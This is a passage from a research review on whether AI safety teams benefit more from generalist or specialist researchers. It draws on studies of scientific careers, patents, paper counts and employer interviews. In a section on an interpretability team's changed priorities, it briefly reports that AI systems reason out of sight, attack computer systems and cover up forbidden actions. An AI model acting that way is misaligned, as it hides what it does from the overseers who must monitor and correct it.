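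Fast change hurt generalists more than it helped specialists. Generalists in fast-changing subfields had 37% less citation-weighted output than generalists in slow-changing ones, after allowing for their earlier records. Specialists in fast-changing subfields had 16% more citation-weighted output than specialists in slow-changing ones. They published only 5% more papers, a difference that could be due to chance.

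The differences did not begin before the collapse, so they are less likely to be part of an older trend. Teodoridis and colleagues found similar results for papers in the top 5% by citations, and when they used the full range of diversification scores instead of the two categories.

The result for slow subfields is harder to explain. Generalists pulled ahead there after the collapse, although little was supposed to have changed in those subfields. A lasting advantage in slow fields wouldn't explain this, because it should have existed before 1989 and the method removes lasting differences between people. Generalists may have brought in Soviet ideas from neighbouring subfields that specialists weren't following. This is speculation, but if that is right, breadth helped people use new knowledge from outside their main subfield.

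### Jobs, journal space and collaborators

Soviet mathematicians also emigrated after the collapse and competed for jobs. If they displaced generalists more easily than specialists, the results might reflect the job market rather than the pace of change. Teodoridis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for mathematicians in Japan, which ranks among the top ten countries for mathematics research and had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. The results were the same, which is good evidence against the job-market explanation.

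The Japanese test is less useful for ruling out competition for journal space. Mathematicians in Japan can submit to the same international journals as Soviet mathematicians, so extra submissions on integral equations could crowd out Japanese papers too. Generalists might have more papers crowded out if their work in a crowded subfield were less advanced. In that case, specialists would do better after a sudden influx of new work partly because they competed better for space, not only because they absorbed the new ideas faster.

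The data also cover only theoretical mathematics, so a mathematician who moved into applied work would seem to have become less productive. If generalists in fast subfields were especially likely to make this move, the study would exaggerate their losses.

The original theory included competition for collaborators. Relative to generalists, specialists' number of collaborators fell by 10% in slow subfields and rose by 37% in fast ones, or by 30% if each collaborator is counted only once. Specialists in slow subfields also worked less with other specialists and more with generalists, again relative to generalists. Generalists in fast subfields worked with other generalists 41% less than generalists in slow subfields did.

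Teodoridis and colleagues conclude that specialists became more desirable collaborators where change was fast, and generalists where it was slow. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion, but successful researchers attract collaborators, so specialists' extra collaborators could be either a cause or a result of their higher output.

Theoretical mathematics is also an unusual setting, because mathematicians need no laboratory and those in the sample averaged only about one collaborator every two years. In a field that depends on large experiments, a generalist might be more useful for coordinating other people's work, or less useful for lack of hands-on skill. The Soviet results also arrived all at once and were mostly finished. A field can change just as fast through a stream of preliminary findings, many of which turn out to be wrong, and following all of them closely may be less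 worthwhile.

Teodoridis and colleagues also note that the Soviet results added to existing mathematics without overturning its foundations. In a scientific revolution, such as the shift from Newtonian physics to Einstein's, specialists may lose their advantage because much of what they know no longer applies, and they may resist the change.

### A cheap sensor that helped outsiders

A study of the Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft released for its Xbox console in 2010, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hackers soon adapted the sensor for other uses, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. Roboticists used it to help robots navigate complex landscapes, and archaeologists used it to let people explore three-dimensional models of historical sites.

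Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, treated the Kinect's unexpected arrival in research as a natural experiment. They matched researchers of similar ability who had never worked on motion sensing but whose earlier work differed in diversity. Those with more diverse earlier work were more successful at bringing the Kinect into their research. Teodoridis (2021), in *Don’t underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, says these researchers were three times as likely to use it as more specialised researchers were.

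That is a large difference, though using a tool is easier than producing important work with it. A researcher with projects on several topics also has more chances to try a new sensor. Nagle and Teodoridis matched people on ability but couldn't assign breadth at random. People who enjoy trying new things may be more likely both to diversify and to buy a Kinect.

The two studies compare different kinds of researchers, which makes their results easier to reconcile. The mathematicians were already working in the subfields that changed, while the Kinect researchers all came from outside motion sensing, so the specialists among them had specialized in other fields. The Kinect study shows that, among outsiders, those with broader experience were more likely to notice and use what had become available. It doesn't show that generalists did better than experts in motion sensing.

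The two changes also affected the need for expertise in opposite ways. Mathematicians had to understand the Soviet results before building on them, and specialists were better prepared to do so. The Kinect did much of the work that had previously required an expert. Teodoridis explains generalists' advantage by arguing that a new technology can substitute for deep expertise and so open a field to people with other skills. Neither study tests this explanation in the other's setting, but it fits both results.

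Outside specialists can also benefit from such a tool if they have help. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the fall in the cost of motion sensing reduced teams' need for motion-sensing specialists and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part by collaborating with generalists. The generalists seem to have connected the new technology with people who had a use for it.

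An employer in a fast-moving field such as AI safety should therefore ask how the field is changing. If new results take years of training to understand, the mathematics study is the better guide. If new tools let people do what only experts could do before, the Kinect study may be more relevant. Both can happen at once, and then the choice depends on which part of the work the new hire will do.

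### One head or several

A team can cover several fields by hiring a specialist in each or by including people who know more than one. *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (Taylor and Greve, 2006) compared these arrangements among comic book creators. Taylor and Greve treated genres as areas of knowledge and looked at both the average value of comics and how much it varied. They expected experience in several genres to produce more extreme results and long experience to raise the average.

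The value of comics varied more when teams made them than when individuals did, but individuals were better at combining knowledge from different genres. This comparison may overstate the ability of individuals with the broadest experience. Creators who have worked in many genres have usually had long careers, and publishers tend to stop hiring people whose comics fail.

Comics are also unusual in that one person can write and draw the whole thing, whereas few people could design, run and analyse a large scientific experiment alone, however broad their knowledge.

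Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras studied teams of inventors in the American electrical and electronics industry, a setting closer to research. They published the final article in 2015, but the figures below come from their 2012 working paper, *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?* The working paper covers 39,894 patents, each by at least two inventors, from 1,987 firms between 1985 and 1999.

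They used the inventors' earlier patents to measure a team's variety separately from its members' breadth. Variety is the number of patent classes, out of 416, in which at least one member had worked. Breadth is the number of classes in which the average member had worked. Suppose two inventors have covered four classes between them. If each has worked in two, with no overlap, the team's variety is 4 and its average breadth is 2. If both have worked in all four, variety is still 4 but average breadth rises to 4.

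When Melero and Palomeras didn't account for breadth, teams that covered more classes had more citations. Once they did, a team's variety of classes no longer had a clear relationship with citations, so variety seems to have been useful only to the extent that it reflected the breadth of individual inventors. Each additional class in the members' average breadth was associated with 2.36% more citations, after adjusting for team size, the number and quality of members' earlier patents, and differences between firms.

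The effect is small. Suppose a team of six, whose members have each worked in three classes, hires someone who has worked in ten. The average number of classes per member rises from three to four, which is associated with about one extra citation for every 42. The two measures are also hard to separate, with a correlation of 0.87, because a team with broad members nearly always covers many classes.

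Another problem, especially for hiring, is that the study measures only the breadth people built up at their current employer. To avoid confusing inventors who shared a name, Melero and Palomeras linked patents to the same person only if the employer was the same too, so an inventor who had worked in five classes at another company would start with none. People who built up breadth at their current employer also got to know their colleagues and the firm's technology there, so a generalist from outside may not bring the same benefit. Melero and Palomeras say the results also held under looser matching by name, which makes this less of a concern.

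Melero and Palomeras suggest several reasons why breadth works better in one person. Someone who knows two fields can see how their ideas fit together without waiting for a colleague to explain them. Generalists can also translate between specialists, are less likely to defend a single point of view, and can tell whether colleagues in other fields are doing their share of the work. The data only partly support the first reason. Patents by broader teams drew on a wider range of classes, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the link between breadth and citations. Melero and Palomeras attribute most of the rest to better communication, fewer conflicts and less shirking, none of which they measured.

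Their published article, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), makes the more limited claim that generalists are especially valuable in uncertain contexts, and acknowledges that a lack of specialised contributions can hold a team back.

### When specialists can divide the work

Other comparisons of teams give mixed results. Melero and Palomeras describe an experiment-like study by Rulke and Galaskiewicz (2000), in which teams of business students ran simulated companies. Teams whose members each had experience in several areas of business did better than teams of specialists from different areas. But they also cite a study of venture capital by Gompers and colleagues (2009), in which firms that invested across many industries did better when each investor specialised. An investor can assess a biotechnology company without much help from the colleague who assesses software companies,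 so these firms may lose little by dividing the work.

How easily a team can divide its work may therefore matter. *Organizing for innovation* argues that teams need less shared knowledge when a technology is modular, meaning its parts connect in standard ways. Programmers can write separate parts of a program if they agree on how the parts will exchange data. Work in chemistry and biology is usually harder to divide, because changing one part can affect the others in complicated ways.

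Given this argument, the patent result is more surprising, because electronics is one of the most modular technologies and teams of narrow specialists should have done well there. Generalists might help more in less modular fields, or modularity might matter less than the argument implies. Melero and Palomeras studied only one industry, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

### Generalist teams and disruptive papers

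The largest comparisons use scientific papers. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues studied 2.8 million scientists and assigned their papers to 292 fields. They called people specialists if at least half of their papers were in one field, and generalists otherwise. After adjusting for team size, year and career age, teams made up entirely of generalists were 31% more likely than teams made up entirely of specialists to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption. That would raise a 5% chance to about 6.5%.

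Generalist teams also cited more atypical combinations of sources, and this advantage grew with the number of fields. The evidence on disruption is less consistent. In another version of the study, *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (2023), specialist teams' chance of a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% as the number of fields rose from three to ten, while generalist teams' chance stayed steady. In the version by Risha and colleagues, both kinds of team became less disruptive as they covered more fields.

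Most employers have teams that mix specialists and generalists, but Risha and colleagues left such teams out. Their results therefore can't show what happens when a group of specialists hires one generalist.

They found that scientists' research styles tend to last. Among scientists with enough papers to follow over time, 77% remained either specialists or generalists throughout their careers. This suggests that an employer can expect a generalist to remain one. But the share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s, so employers who want one now have a smaller share of candidates to choose from.

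The same four researchers later extended this work to whole careers. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measure breadth by how quickly a scientist enters new fields:

number of fields = constant × (number of papers)^β

The exponent β is higher for people who keep entering new fields than for those who stay in a few. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. Each time he doubled his number of papers, his number of fields grew by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, so each doubling added only about 17%. The measure is meant to stay the same if someone simply has a longer career, whereas a simple count of fields would increase.

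Lin and colleagues studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Everyone became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they got older, but the quarter with the highest β (the generalists) remained more likely to do so than the quarter with the lowest (the specialists). Late in their careers, the generalists were about as likely to write such papers as the specialists were at the start of theirs. The generalists also published fewer papers each year, as interdisciplinary scientists did in the study by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko.

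The broadest scientists also kept changing the work they built on. Lin and colleagues found that the source a specialist cited most often over a career was more likely to be one they had first used early on, while generalists were more likely to rely on newer work. Generalists also wrote a larger share of their papers alone and, when they collaborated, tended to choose other generalists.

Papers that cited more fields were less disruptive, but among papers citing the same number of fields, those by all-generalist teams were more disruptive than those by mixed teams or teams of specialists. Lin and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from how generalists learn and collaborate, not just from the range of knowledge they bring.

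This conclusion is uncertain because the disruption index can make newcomers to a field look disruptive even if they have displaced nothing. Adjusting for the number of fields cited also doesn't fully account for the length of the reference list. And scientists who publish for 40 years are a small, successful minority, so the career results don't include generalists who left research early because they had trouble establishing themselves.

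### Generalists who are already on the team

A new hire's value may depend on their colleagues. *Knowledge catalysts* (2024) studied firms that hired inventors from elsewhere. Existing staff often make little use of what a newcomer knows, but the study suggests that they use more of it when there are more generalists among them, especially when the firm is entering an unfamiliar area. To help test whether the generalists caused this, the study used changes in American states' research tax credits, which altered the mix of inventors that firms employed.

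This is a reason to consider the existing team before choosing between a specialist and a generalist. A team that already has people who can follow several fields may benefit more from a specialist. In a team of specialists who seldom use one another's work, another specialist's knowledge could go unused, and a generalist might help the team use the expertise it already has.

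## Who does AI safety research and whom its employers seek

Most published AI safety research seems to come from computer science and related technical fields. Estimates of its volume vary widely because analysts disagree about what counts as safety research.

### The size of the field

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, to include security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles that fit this definition from 2018 to 2023, identified with a machine-learning model. Growth has continued since. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

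At the other extreme, *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 publications from a search of the Scopus database for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI". This search would miss an interpretability paper that used neither phrase.

Two other counts cover narrower parts of the literature. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to assess the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, and counted work on reliability as well as safety.

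| Source | Papers searched | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research in English | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from leading institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | 1995–June 2025 | 608 | not given |

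In the conference data, safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 (0.3%) to 101 of 6,619 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so it is too early to count their citations over 15 years, the window in which highly novel papers did best in the study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan.

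ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. These averages aren't adjusted for subfield or publication year, and safety articles may be concentrated in popular areas of machine learning, so the gap is weak evidence that they are more influential than similar work on other subjects.

All four counts also miss part of the field. According to the LessWrong post, a large part of AI safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the conference data exclude. For example, the data include only nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

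### Topics and authors

Azmi and colleagues found that the publications they examined fell mainly under computer science, engineering and mathematics. Interpretability was the largest topic at the three conferences, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. It was followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness, or making models resist inputs designed to fool them (298), and red-teaming, or attacking models to find their weaknesses (286). Only 26 papers were about policy and governance, but this is a poor measure of how much governance research exists, because governance researchers have little reason to submit to machine-learning conferences.

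Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. By the post's count, about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had an affiliation or acknowledgement linking them to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. The list included the large AI companies. In 2026, 150 of 954 papers (16%) had such a link. The count missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the result. Many people now publishing on AI safety are therefore machine-learning researchers with no visible tie to the field's institutions.

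None of this shows how broad the research is. A computer science paper may cite psychology or law, but no study seems to have measured which fields AI safety papers cite. Nobody seems to have published atypicality or disruption scores for AI safety papers as a group either.

The nearest thing to a study of disruption in AI safety research is *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which applies the disruption index to ICLR papers in general. According to its labelling instructions, an excellent paper, such as a thorough benchmark, may consolidate existing research instead of disrupting it. Benchmarks are a large part of AI safety evaluation, so low disruption scores for the field, if someone calculated them, wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign.

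### Safety and ethics

AI ethics is the field closest to AI safety in subject. It concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions, whereas safety researchers have focused more on loss of control and catastrophic risks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

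Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That overstates the division, because by their own count 51% of these authors had matched keywords from both lists. Co-authors also share the keywords of their joint papers, so every collaboration that crosses the boundary must involve at least one person who has worked on both sides.

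However, one keyword from the other list is enough to put an author in the mixed group. A safety researcher who once mentioned fairness in an abstract would qualify, so the share of people who know both fields well is probably lower than 51%.

Comparisons with chance suggest a real but moderate gap between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

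They also argue that the link between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from how these authors collaborate in general, with a few people having a great many co-authors.

Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact between fields. A safety researcher may read and cite work on ethics for years without writing a paper with an ethicist.

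### What employers say they need

The most detailed accounts of whom employers seek come from MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. In early 2024 it held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which reports on these interviews, sorts people into three types. Connectors create new lines of research, iterators run experiments quickly within an existing one, and amplifiers support other people's research by managing projects and communicating results.

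In 2024 most employers wanted iterators. MATS reported that safety teams at the large AI companies preferred them to amplifiers, and that technical organisations with fewer than ten staff preferred them to machine-learning engineers. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, presumably because they had more projects to coordinate. None of these groups ranked connectors first.

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews. Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. They also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical tasks. In a reply to a reader, MATS added that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of connector and iterator, or for iterators with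 exceptional "research taste", meaning the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without much guidance.

The types describe what people do, not how many fields they know, so this need not be a shift from specialists to generalists. A connector might found a new line of research after 15 years in one field, as Li and colleagues' argument about breakthroughs would suggest, and an iterator might have run experiments in three fields. The interviews are therefore evidence that employers expect originality and judgement to matter more, and both specialists and generalists could offer these.

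Some other needs relate more clearly to breadth. For governance roles, employers most often lacked people who combined knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not understand how agencies, legislatures and regulation work. Much governance work also involves explaining technical issues to people who aren't experts, so candidates need some knowledge of both policy and the technical issues. MATS also recommended that researchers learn about forecasting, the economics of computing and the assumptions behind different research agendas.

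Demand for depth was clearest at the large AI companies, where some staff turn safety research into features of commercial systems. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, this work takes senior software engineering skills usually acquired over years in industry, and companies tend to fill these posts with their existing engineers.

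Experience mattered in nearly every kind of organisation. Technical teams have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they look for candidates who can work independently from the start. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, ahead of qualifications, interviews or publications. Almost every study of breadth relies on publications, so these studies don't include the evidence these employers trust most.

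These are employers' opinions, not a record of whom they hired or how well those people did. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many employers held each view. It interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and trains many of the people they might hire, so employers who recruit in other ways may be missing.

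The predictions deserve particular caution because, when the same reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically assessed this. It did have the impression that the three types were still useful.

### Recruiting from other disciplines

The best-known argument for bringing in outsiders is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI. One of their examples is debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges which made the better case. The method fails if bad arguments easily sway people, and whether they do is a question for psychology.

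Irving and Askell suggested studying debate between AI systems by having people play every role, including the two AI systems. Researchers could then learn how well people judge debates without waiting for AI systems that can argue well. Such experiments need someone who can recruit participants, design a fair test and avoid leading questions, which few machine-learning researchers learn to do.

This is an argument for variety within a team. The social scientist Irving and Askell had in mind could have spent an entire career on experiments with people and know little about machine learning. But they wanted social scientists to work closely with machine-learning researchers, so someone on the team would still have to understand both fields well enough to design a useful experiment.

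PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits more widely. Its fellowship pairs AI safety mentors with researchers who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics. The number of fellows who stay in AI safety doesn't measure how much the programme helped them, because applicants already want to move into the field. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants the programme narrowly rejected.

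Such programmes may matter most as a source of references. A reference from someone in the new field seemed to help the doctoral applicants Xiang and colleagues studied. AI safety employers report relying on the same kind of evidence, which a neuroscientist who has never worked with anyone in AI safety cannot supply.

### How fast priorities change

Even within one topic, the work can change faster than a researcher can train for it. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

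Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what it does is visible only in its internal activity. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of effort into finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

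Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move, reporting in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and testing whether its methods worked.

Someone who joined either team to work on a complete account of neural networks would have seen that goal lose priority within a few years. But monitoring a model's internal activity still requires people who know how to read it, and Anthropic's team continues to do some basic research, so their expertise has not necessarily lost its value. Two teams are too few to show how fast the whole field changes, though both belong to leading companies that other researchers watch.

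AI systems are also taking over more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

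By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The figures cover model development in general, so the share could be higher or lower in safety research. They also don't show which human skills became less necessary. If Claude leads a task that once needed an expert programmer, a researcher without that background may now be able to complete it. But if someone still has to catch subtle errors in the result, the expert may be as useful as before.

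### AI tools and breadth

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI tools affect the range of research. James Evans, who also worked on the 2019 study of small and large teams, is a co-author. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It found 310,957, or 0.75%.

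Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but their comparison can't fully rule out that scientists who take up AI are also more ambitious or have more money.

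The results were different for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues used a model that maps papers by their content, then measured how much of the map a random batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, and the scientists who followed them up engaged with each other 22% less.

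The 4.63% gap is small, and shared vocabulary could account for some of it. Two papers that describe training a neural network may be closer together on the map even if one is about proteins and the other about earthquakes.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Among 227 million works from 46 fields, those that used AI to collect or analyse data were concentrated in fewer topics. They were more likely than other works to cite computer science, but no more likely to cite any other outside field. AI seems to have connected many disciplines to computer science as a new source of methods, but not to each other.

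Neither study shows that using AI makes an individual researcher narrower, because a field can narrow even while the people in it become broader. Suppose ten biologists who work on different organisms all begin to use the same image-recognition method on the same public database. Each is broader than before, having learned something outside biology, but their new papers resemble one another more than their old ones did.

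The results may not carry over to AI safety either. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, and most of the tools in their data are older, such as programs that classify images. Their analysis of language models is preliminary. Unlike image classifiers, current AI systems can explain an unfamiliar field to a user or write the code for an experiment.

Employers' reports about current tools are more relevant but rest on impressions. The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed badly designed code and sent it back, while junior engineers often accepted it and built software that someone later had to rewrite.

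This fits the finding that research teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists than other teams, but only 11% fewer established ones. The finding is weak support at best, because those teams mostly used older AI tools and may have been smaller for other reasons.

In both cases, the comparison is between more and less experienced people. None of these studies compared how much AI helped specialists and generalists with equal experience. The Kinect study made this kind of comparison for an earlier technology. A similar study of current AI systems would follow the work of researchers with similar ability but different breadth, before and after they got access to the systems.

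## What the findings imply for an AI safety hire

Most of the findings on breadth describe papers, but an employer hires a person, and a paper's breadth may not match its author's. For example, a specialist in interpretability can borrow a technique from neuroscience, and a generalist can write a paper that cites only the usual machine-learning conferences.

Papers with unusual sources do well, but favouring the generalist for that reason also assumes that the unusual sources cause the success and that successful papers make AI systems safer. No study seems to have tested these assumptions together, or to have compared the later work of generalists and specialists in AI safety jobs. Advice about particular AI safety jobs is therefore inferred from other kinds of work.

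### Selection

Databases of papers leave out people who never got a research post and projects that nobody wrote up. The study of doctoral admissions by Xiang and colleagues is unusual because it includes applicants the university rejected. Applicants who wanted to change field had slightly lower undergraduate grades, averaging 3.53 out of 4 compared with 3.61 for the others. But the field-changers who enrolled published about as much as their classmates.

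Selection can produce this pattern on its own. Suppose a committee scores applicants out of ten for preparation and for talent, and admits anyone with a total of at least 14. An applicant from another field who scores 5 for preparation needs 9 for talent, while one from the same field who scores 8 needs only 6. Admitted students who changed fields will therefore tend to be more talented than their classmates, which may make up for their weaker preparation. Xiang and colleagues say that if committees choose well, the true disadvantage of changing fields is probably larger than the one they measured among enrolled students.

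Finalists for a job have passed similar screening. If a candidate from another field has reached the final round despite knowing less about AI safety, the employer has already counted that weakness once and has little reason to count it again. But the success of past hires from other fields is not a reason to lower the standard for the next one, because those people had to be exceptional to be hired.

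People also choose their own fields and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a taste for novelty, or a weak attachment to any discipline, could lead someone both to change field and to leave a doctoral programme, in which case changing field would not be the cause of leaving. Establishing the cause matters less to an employer than to a scientist, because if generalists reliably did better work, they would be worth hiring whether or not their breadth was the cause.

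For the same reason, the best studies of cause and effect are not always the best guide to hiring. Comparing researchers only with themselves removes the lasting differences between people that an employer is trying to judge. In Hill and colleagues' data, the pivot penalty was 7.5 percentage points across all authors but 4.1 points when comparing papers by the same author. The smaller figure better estimates what happens when a particular person takes up an unfamiliar subject. The larger figure also reflects differences between people who make large pivots and people who don't, which an employer can partly judge from their papers and references.

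### What citations miss in safety work

Even a reliable forecast of citations would be a poor guide to how much someone's work will reduce risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can evade its monitoring, and the company fixes the problem before release. The evaluator's report may stay confidential and receive no citations, even though it prevented more harm than a popular paper would have.

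Citation counts can also undervalue negative results. If a researcher shows that a method for detecting deception fails on larger models, other teams can stop relying on it, but they have little reason to keep citing a method they no longer use. Much engineering work is also hidden from outsiders. According to MATS, nobody outside the leading AI companies can study the work of building safety measures into commercial systems.

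Some well-cited research may even add to the risk. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discusses scalable oversight, which uses powerful models to produce better training signals for other models. Ngo calls one kind of progress in this area "dual-purpose" because it could also make AI systems more capable. A paper on such a method might get thousands of citations from people who only want to build better products.

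These omissions don't favour breadth or depth, because they could hide good work by either kind of candidate. An employer should therefore ask what other people did differently because of a candidate's work, and then check the answer with those people.

### How much difference breadth could make

The figures from Uzzi and colleagues allow a generous estimate of what a broad hire might add. Papers with both high median conventionality and high tail novelty became hits 9.11% of the time, compared with 5.82% for papers with high conventionality alone. The gap is about 3.3 hits per 100 papers. Suppose a broad hire writes five papers a year, all of them in the first group, while a specialist writes five a year in the second:

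extra hits per year = 5 × (0.0911 − 0.0582) = 0.16

The broad hire would need about six years to produce one more expected hit than the specialist. By then each would have written 30 papers, with an expected 2.7 hits for the broad hire and 1.7 for the specialist. If each paper's success is independent of the others, the specialist would have at least as many hits as the broad hire about 41% of the time.

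The broad hire would have 57% more hits, a large relative advantage that a funder with hundreds of researchers would want. But only 6.7% of the papers in the study had both features, so a broad researcher is unlikely to write only papers of that kind. If breadth moved just one in five of a person's papers into the better group, it would take about 30 years to produce one extra hit. Even that estimate assumes that breadth causes the whole gap between the groups.

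The findings on pivots, by contrast, count against a newcomer. The table's figures are based on the gap between papers by the same author, and on the assumption that the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the pivot.

| Assumption | Hits per 100 papers | Time to a difference of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper gains atypical sources | 3.3 more | 6 years |
| One paper in five gains atypical sources | 0.7 more | 30 years |
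| Every paper has a pivot size of 1 instead of 0 | 4.1 fewer | 5 years |
| Every paper has a pivot size of 0.5 instead of 0 | 2.1 fewer | 10 years |

An employer can't subtract one effect from the other, because only Hill and colleagues defined hits within a field and year. The third row also overstates a newcomer's long-run penalty, since measured pivot size falls as a person publishes in the new field. The penalty applies to specialists from other fields as well as generalists, but a broad candidate who already works on the topic may avoid most of it.

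The uncertainty of hiring can easily outweigh differences this small. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts about the field's hiring needs, says that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. If the correlation were 0.5 and both measures followed a bell curve, the candidate with the better assessment would be the better performer only two-thirds of the time. An employer would probably gain more by improving its assessments than by generally preferring breadth or depth.

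Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references are little use, because every professor describes their students as brilliant. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. But employers also said that even three-month fellowships are often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. A short trial is therefore more useful for a post with a supervisor than for one without.

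### The case for a broad researcher

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) that it is easier to become exceptional by combining skills than by mastering one. His example is proteomics (the study of proteins) and macroeconomic modelling. Becoming one of the world's top experts in either is very hard, but it is much easier to become good enough at both that nobody else is better at both. Such a person is the best qualified in the world for some problems that need the two together.

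Wentworth argues that these opportunities remain open because there are so many combinations. A hundred specialities have only a hundred top experts, but they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. (Wentworth's figures, about 10,000 and a million, count the same combination in different orders.) *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* applies the idea to AI safety and advises newcomers to use whatever knowledge, or combination of knowledge, others in the field lack.

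The argument has limits, some of which Wentworth states. A combination of skills is valuable only if there are useful problems that need it, and being the best table-tennis player among sprinters is not worth much. Someone slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at the other can also take most of those problems. Wentworth also acknowledges that academics find good problems by working with people in other departments, so two specialists may be able to match one person with both skills. The best direct evidence against relying on two specialists is Melero and Palomeras's patent study, which found that breadth within individual inventors mattered more than variety across the team, but the effect was small.

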